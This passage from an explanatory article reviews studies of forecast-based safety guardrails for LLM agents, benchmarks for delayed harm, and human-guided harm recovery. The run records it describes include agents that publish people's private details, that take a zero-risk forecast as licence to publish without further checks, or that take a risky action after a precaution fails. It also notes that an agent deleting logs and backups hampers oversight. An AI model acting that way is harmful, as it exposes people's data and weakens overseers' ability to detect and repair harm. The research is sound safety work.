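In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined three questions that can't be answered from an overall safety score: how much influence forecasts should have over an agent's actions, whether the forecasts are reliable, and whether agents use the forecasts' content.

For the first, they compared agents without forecasts, agents that could request a forecast but were free to ignore it, and agents whose actions had to pass a forecast-based check. They tested four language models on office-style digital tasks from HarnessAudit and simulated household tasks from IS-Bench. In most tests, the same language model served as both agent and forecaster. The table shows scores out of 100 on the digital tasks, where safety means staying within the rules on tools, resources and the flow of information.

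| Model | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: required | Completion: none | Completion: required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Required checks improved safety for all four models, though two of them completed noticeably less work. Optional forecasts made two models slightly less safe. In the household tasks, required checks raised the share of runs that researchers could confirm as both successful and safe from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini, but lowered it for the other three models. With required checks, the models also used about 6.3 times as many tokens in the digital tasks and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks.

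Optional forecasts did little partly because agents often didn't request them. Agents requested forecasts in 25% to 47% of the digital runs and at most 16% of the household runs. In the digital tasks, agents usually changed their proposed action after seeing a forecast, but the recorded rate of corrections from an unsafe action to a safe one was 0% to 20%.

Zhao and colleagues tested reliability by giving seven models the first part of a recorded run and having them predict whether a particular action would be risky, up to six actions ahead in the digital tasks and three in the household ones. Several models detected far fewer risks beyond the first action, even when their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy can stay stable while detection falls because most actions are safe. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but misses every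 risk.

These tests combine two kinds of error, because to predict whether the fourth action will be risky, a model has to guess both what the agent will do and what the action will cause. The tests also don't measure delayed harm directly, since each label concerns the action at that step. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent publishes people's private details at step three and acknowledges the status of the operation at step four. Step four counts as safe, although the details are still public.

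### When an agent ignores the explanation

For the third question, the researchers altered the forecasts but kept the required checks. When they replaced the explanation of each risk with unrelated text, Qwen's safety score was 3.5 points higher than with normal forecasts, but its completion was 10.5 points lower. They conclude that safety can improve without agents using a forecast's content.

However, the unrelated text replaced only the explanation and advice. The guardrail kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky, so it could still block dangerous actions. The same was true when the researchers removed the explanation, damaged it or replaced it with filler. These results suggest that blocking accounts for much of the safety gain, while the explanation helps the agent find another way to finish its task.

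A fifth alteration also reversed the judgement, so the guardrail treated risky actions as safe and vice versa. Safety reached 90.1, higher than with correct forecasts, but completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does almost nothing has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score alone is poor evidence of foresight.

Zhao and colleagues also tried each action in a separate copy of the system instead of forecasting its effects. This shows what an action does immediately, but the safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with ordinary forecasts. More accurate information about a single step didn't prevent violations later in the run.

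Records of individual runs show other ways a forecast can fail to help. In one run, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation that it could publish something, and published it without further checks. In a household task, the forecast suggested a precaution that wasn't possible. The agent tried it, then took the risky action anyway.

These findings don't directly contradict the SafePred results, because the study tested the general approach of checking and revising actions rather than SafePred's full system, and it used different benchmarks and newer agents. SafePred also revises the agent's overall plan, and its completion rate on long-term tasks fell when Chen and colleagues removed that part. The evidence supports letting a guardrail block actions if developers also measure how much useful work it prevents. None of these guardrails has the guarantees that control theory offers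 for machines with an accurate model.

### Tests of harm that arrives later

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks focus on immediate violations and rarely cover delayed or cumulative harm. This makes it hard to tell whether a guardrail can predict such harm or has only learned to recognise suspicious actions.

LPS-Bench, which appeared in the same month as SafePred, partly fills this gap. According to Xiong and colleagues, it tests whether computer-using agents recognise risks while planning long tasks, including risks that come from delayed consequences rather than an obviously harmful instruction. It includes ordinary requests as well as attacks. An agent that does well on this benchmark can notice a danger in advance, but its finished work may not stay safe.

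A more direct test could let an agent finish its task, keep the simulated environment running and count the damage that follows. For the repository, that would mean running the software while other programmers keep changing it for several more weeks. It would also reveal harm that neither the guardrail nor the benchmark's designer had predicted.

### Repairing the damage

Some harm will go unforeseen, so *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what an agent should do afterwards. It defines *harm recovery* as moving a system from a harmful state back to a safe one in the way that best fits people's preferences. In the paper's example, an agent installs a routine update from a software company's official server, which attackers have taken over. The update makes the computer part of a network that attacks other machines. The agent could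 quickly disconnect the computer and stop the malicious program, or wipe the disk, reinstall everything and change all the passwords, which is slower but more thorough.

To learn which recovery plans people prefer, the researchers collected 1,130 pairwise comparisons. Participants tended to favour fast, narrowly targeted plans over plans that were thorough or would prevent the problem from recurring. They often disagreed with one another, with an agreement score of 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

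The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to choose among several plans that an agent proposed. They tested the resulting agent on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on computers running Ubuntu, including recovering files, dealing with exposed personal data and removing malicious programs. Human judges rated its recoveries 120 Elo points above those of the basic agent and 45 above those of an agent that chose plans using a written list of criteria. On the standard Elo scale, these gaps mean winning about 67% and 56% of head-to-head comparisons.

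Participants rated written plans without seeing how the plans turned out, so the ratings used to train this model are also a form of foresight feedback. If people underestimate the chance that a problem will return, the model will learn to choose repairs that look good now and fail later.

Li and colleagues also assume that something has already detected the harm, but detection is often the hardest part when harm is delayed. In the repository, nobody may notice the missing tests until a fault reaches customers three weeks later. An agent could then restore the tests from a backup, but it couldn't undo the customers' losses. Recovery also depends on logs and backups that survive the original task, so an agent that deletes them to tidy up can make later harm harder to detect and repair.
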